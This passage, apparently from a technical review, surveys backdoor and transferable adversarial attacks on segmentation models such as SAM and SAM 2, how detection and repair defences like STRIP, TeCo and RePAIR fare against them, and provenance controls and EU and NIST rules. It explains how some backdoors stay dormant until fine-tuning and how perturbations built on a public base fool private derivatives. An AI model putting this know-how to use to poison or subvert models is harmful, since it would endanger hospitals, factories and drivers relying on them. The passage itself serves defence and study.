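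Yang and colleagues tested the backdoored base on ImageNet images with the trigger added, but without a learned prompt. It chose the attacker's class for 0.1% of them, the same as a clean model and about what chance would give with 1,000 classes. If this is right, someone who inspects only the downloaded base could test the exact trigger and see nothing unusual, because the backdoor also needs a learned prompt to activate.

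Another result in the same test looks wrong. All three classifiers have identical error rates on triggered images in their clean and backdoored versions. For ResNet50, that rate is 24.16%, yet the backdoored version misclassifies about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images, and adding a white square should not make it more accurate. The rows for the backdoored models may repeat the clean models' results by mistake, which would weaken the evidence that the trigger does nothing on its own.

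The backdoor can work when someone tests the finished model with the learned prompt in place, but the tester still needs the trigger. Yang and colleagues ran three detection tools on finished models, and the tools also missed most of the backdoors.

Further training on clean images did not reliably remove BadBone. One repair method fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean ImageNet images, then uses that copy to guide a second round of training. Afterwards, the backdoored ResNet50 still had an attack success rate of 99.1% on CIFAR-10.

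Another method, CLP, did remove the backdoor from ResNet18, but Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. A clean ResNet18 scored only 54.1% on that task, so most of the accuracy that CLP removed had come from the attacker's training. A user who wanted a safe model might accept that loss.

The attack depends on the attacker knowing roughly what the user will do. When the attacker rehearsed on STL-10, another set of everyday objects, and the user trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 97.6%. When the attacker rehearsed on classifying faces by gender, the ASR was 79.3%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.5%, close to random guessing among its ten classes, so the user would not keep the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the user does not follow the attacker's list of output meanings.

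These experiments do not show that BadBone would work on segmentation. A learned prompt for SAM can replace the user's click in the mask decoder instead of adding a border to the image, and SAM outputs a mask without class labels. The closest equivalent would be a tampered SAM that a factory adapts with a learned prompt for automatic inspection. An attacker might be able to rehearse that adaptation too, but would have to control a whole mask instead of one label.

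### Dormant Backdoor: fine-tuning that activates the attack

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which ordinary fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker knew what data the user would train on. Li, Wang and colleagues say theirs requires no prior knowledge of the user's task.

The attacker simulates fine-tuning on substitute data and adjusts the base model and the trigger so that the simulated training strengthens the backdoor. In the formula above, s(θ) is close to zero in the released model, so the trigger has little effect. The attacker chooses the weights so that ∇s(θ) · Δ is positive for the changes Δ that fine-tuning is likely to make.

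The attack does not require every user to make the same changes. Users all start from the same weights and usually train with similar methods, so their changes may have enough in common for the attacker to exploit. The attack should be less reliable if a user trains very differently from the simulation, for example by changing only a part of the model that the attacker expected to change very little.

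Li, Wang and colleagues report that the base model behaves much like a clean one before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning reliably strengthens the backdoor across diverse datasets and training methods. They name no tasks or models in their abstract and give no success rates, so the abstract is no basis for assuming that the attack works on SAM or any other segmentation model.

If the attack works as described, inspecting the base model and then fine-tuning it on clean data would not protect the user. The backdoor would be too weak to notice during the inspection, and fine-tuning would strengthen it. The user would have to inspect the model again after fine-tuning and after any later training.

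The rise in BadVSFM's success rate after fine-tuning is not evidence of this kind of attack. BadVSFM already worked on most triggered frames with point prompts beforehand, and it was not designed to respond to fine-tuning.

### Adversarial images designed on the public base

A customised model can inherit a weakness even if nobody tampered with the base, the data or the training. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker who studies only the public version of SAM could fool private models derived from it. The attacker creates adversarial examples by altering each image so slightly that a person is unlikely to notice.

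To create one, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes a model's output on the altered image differ as much as possible from its output on the original:

max L(f(x), f(x + δ)), with δ no larger than ε

Here f is the model, x is the original image, L measures the difference between the two outputs, and ε limits the size of the change. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which pixel changes increase the difference. They cannot do this directly for a private model, so they use another model as a substitute and hope that the altered image fools both.

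Earlier attacks of this type usually relied on a substitute model trained for the same task on similar data. An attacker without a good substitute could send thousands of test images to the private model and observe its outputs, but this is slow and conspicuous. Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the private model's task nor its training data, and uses the original SAM as the substitute. The attacker must still be able to obtain and alter the image that the private model will process.

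The attack targets the image encoder. Xia and colleagues describe a common way of adapting SAM, in which developers fine-tune the image encoder but train the small prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. The private model's image encoder therefore keeps much of what Meta trained, even though its decoder may have little in common with SAM's. If the altered image's embedding is very different from the original image's, any decoder that relies on it is likely to draw the wrong mask.

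Fine-tuning makes the attack harder because it changes how the encoder responds to each pixel. A small alteration that changes SAM's embedding a great deal may have less effect on the private model's. Xia and colleagues address this in two ways:

- They prepare a general pattern in advance that disrupts SAM on most images and that they can quickly adapt to a particular one. The aim is to exploit weaknesses that remain after fine-tuning.
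- While adapting the pattern, they add noise to the calculation to imitate the unknown effects of fine-tuning. This favours changes that work on a range of similar encoders over changes that work only on the original SAM.

The paper reports that the combined attack misled various models derived from SAM, and that adding its method to existing attacks made them transfer better.

The risk should depend on how much the user has changed the encoder. If they trained only the decoder or a learned prompt, the private model computes the same embedding as SAM, so the attacker can predict it exactly. The attacker still doesn't know how the decoder will respond, but doesn't have to allow for changes in the encoder. A user who confirms that the frozen weights match Meta's can rule out tampering with them, but the attacker can download the same weights.

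The name of the training method does not reliably indicate how much the encoder has changed. In the SAM 3 experiment on colon tumours, the measured changes from full fine-tuning were mostly in the mask decoder, while those from LoRA were mostly in the image encoder.

Keeping the training data private does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never uses that data. Hiding which base model the developer used might make the attack harder, but SAM is an obvious guess. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered images with correct masks to the training set, addresses the weakness more directly. However, it requires extra computing, may lower accuracy on ordinary images, and may not protect against alterations unlike those used in training.

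*Vanish into Thin Air* found that user prompts make such attacks less effective on SAM 2, so results on the original SAM may not apply to it. A derivative that works without user prompts would lack that protection, so an automatic inspection system could be easier to fool than one that relies on a person's clicks.

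## Detecting and repairing a backdoored segmentation model

Clean fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, so users need other ways to detect or disable one. Researchers have borrowed several methods from image classification, but on segmentation models most of them detected triggers little better than chance or barely weakened the attack. Brosch and Maag designed RePAIR for segmentation and published it in October 2026. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) on street scenes to below 8%, but it assumes that the model has named classes, which SAM's masks lack.

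### What a defender has to work with

A hospital that trains its own model can examine every training image. A hospital that downloads weights usually can't, and a company that sends its images to someone else's server sees only the model's output. The table sorts the detection and repair methods by what the defender needs to use them.

| The defender needs | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
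| Training data and control of the training | Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) | Finds images the model learns unusually fast and makes it unlearn them |
| Training data and the trained model | Spectral Signatures | Removes images whose internal features are outliers |
| Weights and clean images | Pruning | Removes channels that clean images barely activate |
| Weights and clean images | Segment Cleanse | Reconstructs possible triggers and retrains the model against them |
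| Weights and clean images | Beatrix | Checks how internal features occur together |
| Weights and unlabelled images | RePAIR | Compares the inner layers with the final output |
| Inputs and outputs | STRIP | Measures how uncertain the output becomes when the image changes |
| Inputs and outputs | TeCo | Measures how well the output survives different kinds of image damage |

STRIP needs the model's output probabilities as well as the mask. Both STRIP and TeCo need some clean images so that the defender knows which scores are normal.

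### Why segmentation weakens the signal

A backdoor trigger changes a classifier's whole output, but in segmentation it may change only the labels on the pixels of one car. Most of the detection methods borrowed from classification still give each image a single score.

Suppose cars fill 5% of every street scene, and a trigger lowers the model's uncertainty on car pixels from 0.40 to 0.10. The average over the whole image falls by only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which is 0.3 standard deviations if the average varies across clean scenes with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, a detector using this average and given one triggered and one clean scene would pick out the triggered one about 58% of the time. If the output were a single label, the same 0.30 drop would shift the score by six standard deviations, and the detector would almost never be wrong.

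These numbers are invented, but the 58% corresponds to a standard measure, AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Another measure, recall, is the share of triggered images that the detector flags.

### Searching the training data

ABL relies on classifiers often learning a trigger faster than the ordinary task. It picks out the training images with the lowest error early in training, then trains the model to do worse on them. In Brosch and Maag's tests, ABL isolated 1% of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, or about 30. Nearly 300 were poisoned, so it could have caught at most about a tenth of them.

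The model may learn the false road label quickly, but the error on a training image also includes the error on correctly labelled buildings and trees. Zhang, Tian and colleagues found that the errors on clean and poisoned images largely overlapped. In their tests with ConvNeXt-T on driving scenes, ABL reduced the success rate of BadSeg's car-to-road attack from 94% to 78%, but reduced the pavement-to-road attack's only from 93% to 91%. Mean IoU on clean images fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, compared with 0.632 for an untampered model. The success rate of the hidden backdoor attack fell only from 18% to 16%, although the researchers write that ABL can mitigate simpler attacks such as this one.

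ABL looked stronger in Brosch and Maag's tests, reducing ConSeg's attack success rate on DeepLabV3+ from 86% to 1%, but average IoU on clean images fell from 73% to 41% on that model and from 76% to 23% on SegFormer. As with the fine-tuned DeepLabV3+, the low attack success rate may therefore reflect damage to the model rather than recovery.

Spectral Signatures examines a trained model's internal features for all the training images that share a label. It finds the direction in which these features vary most and discards the images that lie furthest along it. In a classifier, images of cars that an attacker has labelled "road" tend to form a separate group among the real roads. A street scene has many labels, so there is no obvious group to compare it with, and a summary of the whole scene mixes the car's features with those of everything around it. SAM's training masks have no class labels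 to group by.

Neither method can help someone who receives only weights, as BadVSFM's victims do.

### Removing channels and reconstructing triggers

Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses parts of the network that do little on ordinary images. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the channels of a late layer by how active they are, and switches off the quietest. (A channel is one of the many feature maps that a layer computes.)

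When Zhang, Tian and colleagues removed 10% of the final layer's channels, the car-to-road attack still changed 93% of its target pixels, and the pavement-to-road attack became slightly stronger. They suggest that segmentation models spread trigger features over many channels and locations. Brosch and Maag also pruned 10% of channels and found almost no benefit. On DeepLabV3+, pruning raised the object-free attack's success rate from 61% to 71%.

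Pruning only a late layer is a limited test of the idea, because an earlier layer may already have replaced the car's features with road features. Removing channels from earlier layers might work better but could also harm ordinary predictions more.

Segment Cleanse tries to work out what the trigger looks like by adapting Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier choose a given class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. The defender then retrains the model so that the pattern no longer works.

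In Brosch and Maag's tests, Segment Cleanse used 1,000 clean images and retrained only the decoder. On DeepLabV3+, it nearly eliminated three older attacks that use small patches, but the success rate of ConSeg, whose trigger is a natural object, stayed at 86.23%. Segment Cleanse probably found no trigger and left the model unchanged. A natural object such as a motorcycle varies in shape, colour and size, so a search for one small pattern could easily miss it.

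### Checking images as they arrive

STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix try to detect an image containing a trigger when the model receives it. Zhang, Tian and colleagues adapted all three to segmentation and tested them on nine attacks. The table gives the range of results across the attacks.

| Method | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.02–0.11 | 0.43–0.52 |
| TeCo, most sensitive setting | 0.12–0.38 | 0.48–0.61 |
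| Beatrix, images grouped by largest class | 0–0.10 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Beatrix, images grouped by a chosen class | 0–0.55 | 0.50–0.66 |

STRIP changes the image, for example by blending another picture into it, and measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions. In a classifier, a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label, so the predictions stay unusually confident. For segmentation, the team measured uncertainty at each pixel and combined the values into one score, which dilutes the signal as in the example above. Blending might also hide BadSeg's faint triggers, in which case the model would treat the triggered image like any other.

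TeCo checks an image for a trigger by corrupting it in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression. A classifier's prediction for a clean image usually withstands the different corruptions about equally well, whereas a trigger may still work after noise but not after blur. In segmentation, results for clean images can also be uneven. Blur may erase a distant pedestrian from the mask of a street scene but leave the road intact, so uneven results are weaker evidence of a trigger than they are in classification.

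Beatrix measures which internal features tend to occur together in images of the same class. A street scene has no single class, so the team first grouped images by the class that covered the most pixels, which was often road. Grouping them by a chosen class instead, such as car, raised recall for the pavement-to-road attack to 0.55, but recall for the car-to-road attack was zero. The team attributes the better result to the large area the pavement attack changes, which fits the explanation that whole-image scores dilute small changes.

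False alarms make even the best results hard to use. The paper's figures imply that Beatrix caught 55% of images with the pavement trigger but also flagged 24% of clean ones. At its most sensitive setting, TeCo caught 38% of images with the car-to-road trigger and flagged about 16% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 contained a trigger, then among 100,000 images TeCo would catch 38 of the 100 triggered ones and raise about 16,000 false alarms.

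The paper's AUC values for TeCo change with the detection threshold, which a true AUC cannot do. They match the average of recall and the share of clean images passed at that threshold, and the Beatrix values follow the same pattern. The accuracy scores for TeCo also do not fit the stated test set of 500 clean and 500 triggered images. A detector that flags nothing would be 50% accurate on that set, but the paper reports 66.8% in one case. These faults do not affect the low recall figures, though a better choice of score might separate the images more clearly.

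### Tests on SAM 2

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested five defences on a SAM 2 model with the BadVSFM backdoor, which makes objects vanish. The defences were fine-tuning, pruning, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and PGBD, a 2025 method that uses typical examples, called prototypes, to adjust a model's internal features. The table gives the ASR on DAVIS for each type of user prompt, and IoU on clean frames with a point prompt.

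| Defence | ASR, point | ASR, box | ASR, mask | IoU, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 91.5% | 92.3% | 46.7% | 0.544 |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% | 0.538 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 0.820 |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% | 0.834 |
| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% | 0.544 |

Pruning 30 channels gave the largest reduction, 5.9 percentage points, when the model was prompted with masks, but it made the attack stronger with point and box prompts. Two apparently identical BadVSFM experiments differed by nearly as much, so even this reduction may be due to chance.

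STRIP and Spectral Signatures only flag suspicious samples, and flagging alone cannot explain why IoU rose above 0.8. The team presumably removed the flagged samples and retrained the model, but the paper does not describe that step or give the share of triggered frames that either method caught. The PGBD results with point prompts are identical to those for pruning five channels on every measure, including J&F, so one set may be a copying error.

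A user prompt also weakens STRIP's signal. STRIP treats a stable output as a warning, but when a user clicks on a dog, even a clean SAM 2 should keep outlining the dog after small changes to the picture.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues write that comprehensively adapting existing defences was beyond the scope of their work. Five methods failed against one backdoor in the forms they tried. They leave designing a defence for promptable video models as an open problem. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested no defence against their attacks on SAM 2.

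### How RePAIR restores a label

When a trigger makes a model's final layer label a car as road, the inner layers may still represent a car. RePAIR uses that inner representation to correct the label without changing the model's weights. It needs a set of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger, but the user doesn't have to know the trigger or which classes the attacker chose.

It works in six steps, the first three of which take place before the model goes into use:

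1. RePAIR derives a second opinion from the inner layers. In DeepLabV3+, it averages the internal features of all the pixels that the model labels as car, then does the same for every other class. It can then assign any pixel to the class with the most similar average. SegFormer spreads this evidence over several layers, so RePAIR trains a small classifier to combine them.
2. It looks for a pair of classes that the inner and final layers confuse unusually often in one direction. Many pixels that are "car" inside but "road" in the output suggest a car-to-road backdoor.
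3. It selects reference images in which the evidence for cars looks sound. If fewer than 24 images pass, or they cover less than 75% of the classes, RePAIR stays inactive.
4. On each new image, it marks pixels where the output is road but the inner layers indicate car. It also marks pixels whose probability of road is too high compared with similar reference pixels.
5. It moves the features of the marked pixels towards those of cars in the reference images and runs the rest of the network again. If the label is still wrong, it adjusts the scores for car and road directly.
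6. It cancels any change that would create new road pixels outside the marked area.

### Moving probability from car to road

Brosch and Maag describe the attack as a transfer of probability from the victim class to the target class. For a car that the attacker wants to label as road, the formula is

q = p + ξ(e<sub>road</sub> − e<sub>car</sub>)

Here p lists the pixel's class probabilities without the trigger, q lists them with the trigger, and ξ is the amount of probability transferred. The vector e<sub>road</sub> has a 1 in the position for road and 0 everywhere else, and e<sub>car</sub> is defined the same way for car.

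Suppose the model gives a pixel a probability of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for road and 0.1 for everything else. If the trigger moves 0.3 from car to road, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.5, and the label flips to road. The gap between the two classes shrinks by twice the amount moved, because car loses that amount and road gains it. Road therefore overtakes car once the trigger moves more than half the original gap, which is (0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.25.

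Road must also have a higher probability than every other class. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for car, 0.35 for pavement, 0.15 for road and 0.10 for the rest. Moving 0.15 from car to road is more than half the gap between them (0.125), but it leaves car at 0.25 and road at 0.30, so the pixel's label becomes pavement. The label becomes road only if the transfer exceeds 0.20.

A defender who knew ξ could reverse the attack in the first example exactly by moving 0.3 back from road to car. RePAIR works without ξ or the original probabilities, so it uses the reference images to estimate how far to correct each pixel.

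The score adjustment in step 5 shows how this works. RePAIR raises the raw score for car and lowers the one for road by equal amounts until car leads by a margin m. The total adjustment is

d = max(0, m − ln(q<sub>car</sub>/q<sub>road</sub>))

and each score changes by d/2. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the logarithm is −0.22. If m were 0.5, d would be 0.72, and the adjustment would change the probabilities to about 0.56 for car and 0.34 for road. In some cases RePAIR applies only part of this correction.

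The remaining ASR depends on how many attacked pixels RePAIR misses and how many it marks but fails to correct. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of car pixels, and RePAIR misses 2% of these and fails to correct 3% of those it marks. The remaining ASR is 0.95 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03), or about 4.7%, as long as the repair creates no new errors of the same kind. If the inner layers no longer contain evidence of a car, the share of missed pixels can be much higher.

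### Results on street scenes

Brosch and Maag tested RePAIR and Segment Cleanse against eight attacks, using Cityscapes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each attack, and the last row gives the average IoU on clean images.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR | SegFormer, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, trigger near victim | 88.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 26.4% | 21.1% | 0% |
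| Influencer, random labels | 97.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 28.7% | 22.7% | 0% |
| ConSeg | 86.2% | 86.2% | 1.5% | 89.2% | 75.5% | 0.5% |
| Object-free | 60.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 45.3% | 37.0% | 0% |
| BadSeg, car to road | 95.5% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 87.4% | 80.7% | 0% |
| BadSeg, car to person | 97.0% | 94.2% | 1.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 0% |
| BadSeg, road to car | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0% |
| BadSeg, pavement to road | 96.8% | 37.0% | 7.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
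| Mean IoU, clean images | 73.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 72.3% |

Segment Cleanse slightly outperforms RePAIR on three attacks against DeepLabV3+, but RePAIR is far more consistent, leaving at most 7.86% of victim pixels with the attacker's label on DeepLabV3+ and at most 0.54% on SegFormer.

RePAIR lowers the mean IoU of the eight SegFormer models on clean images by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The lowest score among them was 48.3% without a defence and 53.1% with RePAIR. If these scores belong to the same model, that model improved and the other seven lost an average of 4.7 points.

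As with fine-tuning, a near-zero ASR does not prove that the model recognises the cars again. RePAIR pushes the attacked pixels towards the car class, so many have probably recovered. Confirming this would require reporting the share of attacked car pixels labelled "car" after the repair.

### Where RePAIR may fail

RePAIR was less effective on PASCAL VOC, where the attacks made models label people as background. On DeepLabV3+, between 5.4% and 19.7% of the victim pixels still had the attacker's label after repair. BadSeg had the highest rate, down from 92.1% before repair. Repair again worked better on SegFormer, where at most 0.5% of victim pixels kept the attacker's label.

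Brosch and Maag point out that the background class in PASCAL VOC covers many unrelated things. Its average features therefore describe no particular kind of object, and ordinary confusion between people and background can resemble an attack. After repair, mean IoU on clean images averaged 58.2% on DeepLabV3+ and 76.2% on SegFormer. The paper doesn't report these scores for the undefended models, so any loss of accuracy from the repair on this dataset is unknown.

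A user who has just downloaded a model may get no protection from RePAIR the first time the trigger appears in their images. The contradiction between inner and final layers appears when the trigger is present, so a set of clean images may contain no sign of the backdoor. For SegFormer, RePAIR also requires a group of at least 12 suspicious images. The paper does not report the share of triggered images in the set that RePAIR used.

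The paper also doesn't report any test on an untampered model. Pavement and road look similar, so an untampered model may confuse them, and RePAIR might mistake that confusion for a backdoor. Its checks should make this less likely, but a user who suspects every download needs to know how often they fail.

An attacker who knows about RePAIR could also train the inner layers to represent the car as road, so that the second opinion matches the output. All eight attacks in the tests come from earlier work, and their developers had no reason to design them to evade this defence.

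BadVSFM already does something similar to SAM 2's image encoder, so RePAIR would probably find little of the original object left to restore.

Even with a weaker backdoor, RePAIR would not transfer directly to SAM, and Brosch and Maag report no test on that model. If "object" and "not object" were treated as two classes, their meaning would change with every prompt. A dog is the object when the user clicks on it, but background when the user clicks on the sofa. So averaging the features of everything SAM has marked as an object would produce no useful reference.

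A customised SAM that works without user prompts is a better candidate. If it always outlines tumours, "tumour" and "not tumour" have fixed meanings, and their average features could be informative. But "not tumour" would be as varied as the background in PASCAL VOC, where RePAIR was weaker on one of the two models.

### What a buyer can test without knowing the trigger

A buyer who tests a model on 3,000 of their own images and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on similar images is below about 0.1%, but this limit does not apply to images that contain a trigger.

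The buyer can guess at triggers by pasting patches, logos and everyday objects into test images and checking whether distant parts of the mask change. A large, repeatable change would justify rejecting the model. Finding no such change proves little, because the buyer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. Placement may matter too, because a model trained with a patch in one corner might ignore the same patch elsewhere. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried six trigger placements, BadVSFM's attack success rate with point prompts stayed between 92.8% and 95.4%, but the accuracy on clean frames differed each time, which suggests they trained a separate model for each placement.

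The buyer can use its existing images to look for natural triggers. For a driving model, the buyer can compare how accurately the model segments cars in scenes with and without motorcycles, then repeat this for other pairs of classes. With 19 classes, there are 19 × 18 = 342 possible pairings of a victim class with a trigger class. At the usual 5% significance level, about 17 would look suspicious by chance. The test would still detect a backdoor as strong as ConSeg, which changes more than 85% of car pixels, at a much stricter threshold. The masks used to measure accuracy must come from someone independent of the model's supplier.

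Promptable models allow an easier check that needs no true masks. In the DAVIS tests, a clean SAM 2 never returned an empty mask when the user drew a box around an object. The version with BadVSFM's standard patch returned one in 92.2% of triggered frames. A buyer can therefore record every empty mask that follows a box prompt and run the original SAM 2 on the same image. If the original outlines the object, the customised model needs investigation. Specialised images will produce more failures unrelated to a backdoor than everyday video, and the check helps little with targets that the original model cannot outline either.

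The buyer can also compare the masks the model returns for different prompts. The same backdoored model returned an empty mask in 92.2% of triggered frames with a box prompt, but in only 48.3% with a mask prompt. So in at least 43.9% of triggered frames, only the box prompt produced an empty mask. For a still image, the comparison takes little time because the model can reuse the image embedding. The buyer can get the mask prompt from the original model, though a rough mask might work less well than the true masks used in the experiment. An attacker could avoid both checks by making the model return a small or misplaced mask instead of an empty one.

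If an image fails one of these checks, the buyer can cover one part of it at a time and rerun the whole model. If a missing object reappears when a distant patch of background is covered, that is strong evidence that the patch caused the failure. The cover has to be large enough, because BadVSFM still succeeded in 68.1% of frames with a point prompt when three quarters of the trigger was hidden. Covering parts of the image will not expose triggers like those of WaNet and FIBA, which alter the whole frame.

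## Provenance controls and legal duties

Tests of a model's behaviour can easily miss a backdoor, so buyers also need to know the model's provenance: who made it, from which data and weights, and whether anyone has changed it since. File hashes and digital signatures can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest or that the training data were sound. EU law will require makers of high-risk AI systems to protect those systems against poisoning, but for medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028.

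### File hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a download matches the one the developer published, the user has the developer's file.

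This check is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. An intruder who can replace a file on a hub may also be able to edit the hash on the same page, so the developer's own website is a better source for the hash.

Hashes can protect training data too. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the images. If the dataset's provider publishes hashes, anyone who downloads the images can detect the replacements. But the hashes will still match if an attacker poisoned an image or mask before the provider computed them.

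A hash comparison also shows only whether two files are identical. Storing SAM 3's weights in two bytes each instead of four changes the file's hash, although the model behaves almost identically. Merging a LoRA into the weights changes it too, and users cannot tell from the hash whether the LoRA is malicious. If the publisher supplies the LoRA as a separate file, users can check the base model against Meta's copy, leaving only the small LoRA file unverified.

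Pinning a version means telling the software to fetch one exact release instead of the newest. Hugging Face gives every version of a repository its own identifier, which users can specify. Pinning would have protected people who had tested the two trojan-carrying language models before the attacker altered their chat templates. It also blocks legitimate fixes, so someone has to review each update and change the pinned version. Users who also keep a copy will still have the model if the owner deletes the repository.

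### What a signature proves

A digital signature connects a set of hashes to an identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including weights and configuration files. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, it writes each file's path and hash in a list.
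2. The publisher signs the list with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
4. The user confirms that the signer is the person or organisation they expected.

If the publisher included the configuration and loading code in the list, signing the whole list prevents an attacker from replacing either one while leaving the weights intact.

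The fourth step is essential because anyone can sign a model. An attacker who uploads a fake under a similar name can validly sign it under that name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a free signing tool whose verification command therefore requires the expected identity and the service that confirms it. The format also allows self-signed certificates, which no outside organisation vouches for. These can show that two releases were signed with the same key, but not who holds it.

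Signatures would help if someone stole a developer's hub password, because the thief could replace the model but could not sign the new files without the developer's signing key or account. This protection works only if users reject unsigned files, since otherwise the thief could delete the signature.

A signature does not protect users when the publisher is the attacker. The publisher of a BadSAM adapter could sign it, and every signature check would succeed. An honest laboratory could also sign a model without knowing that an annotator had poisoned the masks.

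### Training records and component lists

A signed training record would cover more of the model's history. It could contain hashes of the base weights, training images, masks and finished model, along with the code and settings. The OpenSSF format does not yet include all of this, but Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among the details the foundation hopes to add.

A hospital could publish hashes of confidential scans without releasing the scans. Outsiders could not check the images for poisoning, but an auditor with access could later confirm that the hospital had handed over the same files it used for training. However, anyone who already has an exact copy of a scan could use the hashes to tell that it was in the training set.

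The person who trains the model also writes the record, and can lie in it. An auditor could test the record by repeating the training, but NIST notes that the randomness in machine learning makes this harder. Even if the record is accurate, the repeated training will usually produce slightly different weights and therefore a different hash. The auditor would have to decide how large a difference in weights is suspicious, and the experiments on segmentation backdoors give no threshold.

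Records are also useful after an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", a technique for tracing a model's bad behaviour back to the training samples that caused it. Suppliers can use it only if they have kept those samples.

A component list, often written in a standard format such as CycloneDX or SPDX, names the base model, datasets and software libraries in a product. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, Sharif argues that these formats document a model's history but provide no cryptographic proof of it. A publisher can leave out a dataset or name the wrong base model. An accurate list still saves time when someone discovers a compromised component, because a supplier can search the list to see which products are affected.

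### How widely publishers use signatures

Some large publishers and hubs have started to use model signing. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of Granite models how to check a signature and which email address the signer should have. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OpenSSF format, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

These examples do not show what share of segmentation models are signed. Granite is not a customised SAM, and a hub that supports signing may still host many unsigned models. A buyer can look for a signature file in the repository they plan to use, and ask the publisher for one if it is missing.

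Signing model files also does not help a hospital that sends its scans to a company's server, because the hospital never receives the files. According to Sharif, no production system signs individual outputs to tie them to a particular model version and its training data. The hospital therefore has to trust the company's statement about which model produced a mask.

### NIST's advice

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning and possible defences. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, so a supplier has no legal duty to follow it.

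The guidance recommends combining ordinary software security with provenance information for data and models. It warns that scanning model files for vulnerabilities is not enough to find a poisoned model. It calls robustness against poisoned models in the supply chain a "critical open problem". Most of the backdoor defences it reviews were built for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, which is consistent with their poor results on segmentation.

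Its most practical advice is to treat a model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system to limit the harm from a bad output. Tumour software, for example, could send every empty mask to a doctor instead of reporting that the scan shows no tumour. This would reduce the harm from an attack that erases masks, even if nobody detected the backdoor, but not from one that makes a tumour look slightly smaller.

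### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and it covers both data poisoning and model poisoning. NIST uses "model poisoning" for attacks that modify the trained model directly, so a backdoored image encoder would be an example. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, notes that a model's output can also change in unwanted ways without an attacker. A supplier therefore has to prepare for ordinary changes, such as the use of a new scanner, as well as for attacks, such as poisoning by a malicious annotator.

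The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in employment and education, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, attributes the second delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards.

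Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether replacing an adapter would count.

Many factory systems will probably fall outside these duties because they are not safety components. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. Cooley adds that AI that merely assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A model that detects scratches on phone cases would probably meet both conditions. The Omnibus moves most of the requirements for AI safety components in machinery into the EU's separate machinery rules, which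 the Commission must extend by 2 August 2028.

The rules for AI-enabled medical devices may change again. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for these products.

### The FDA's guidance

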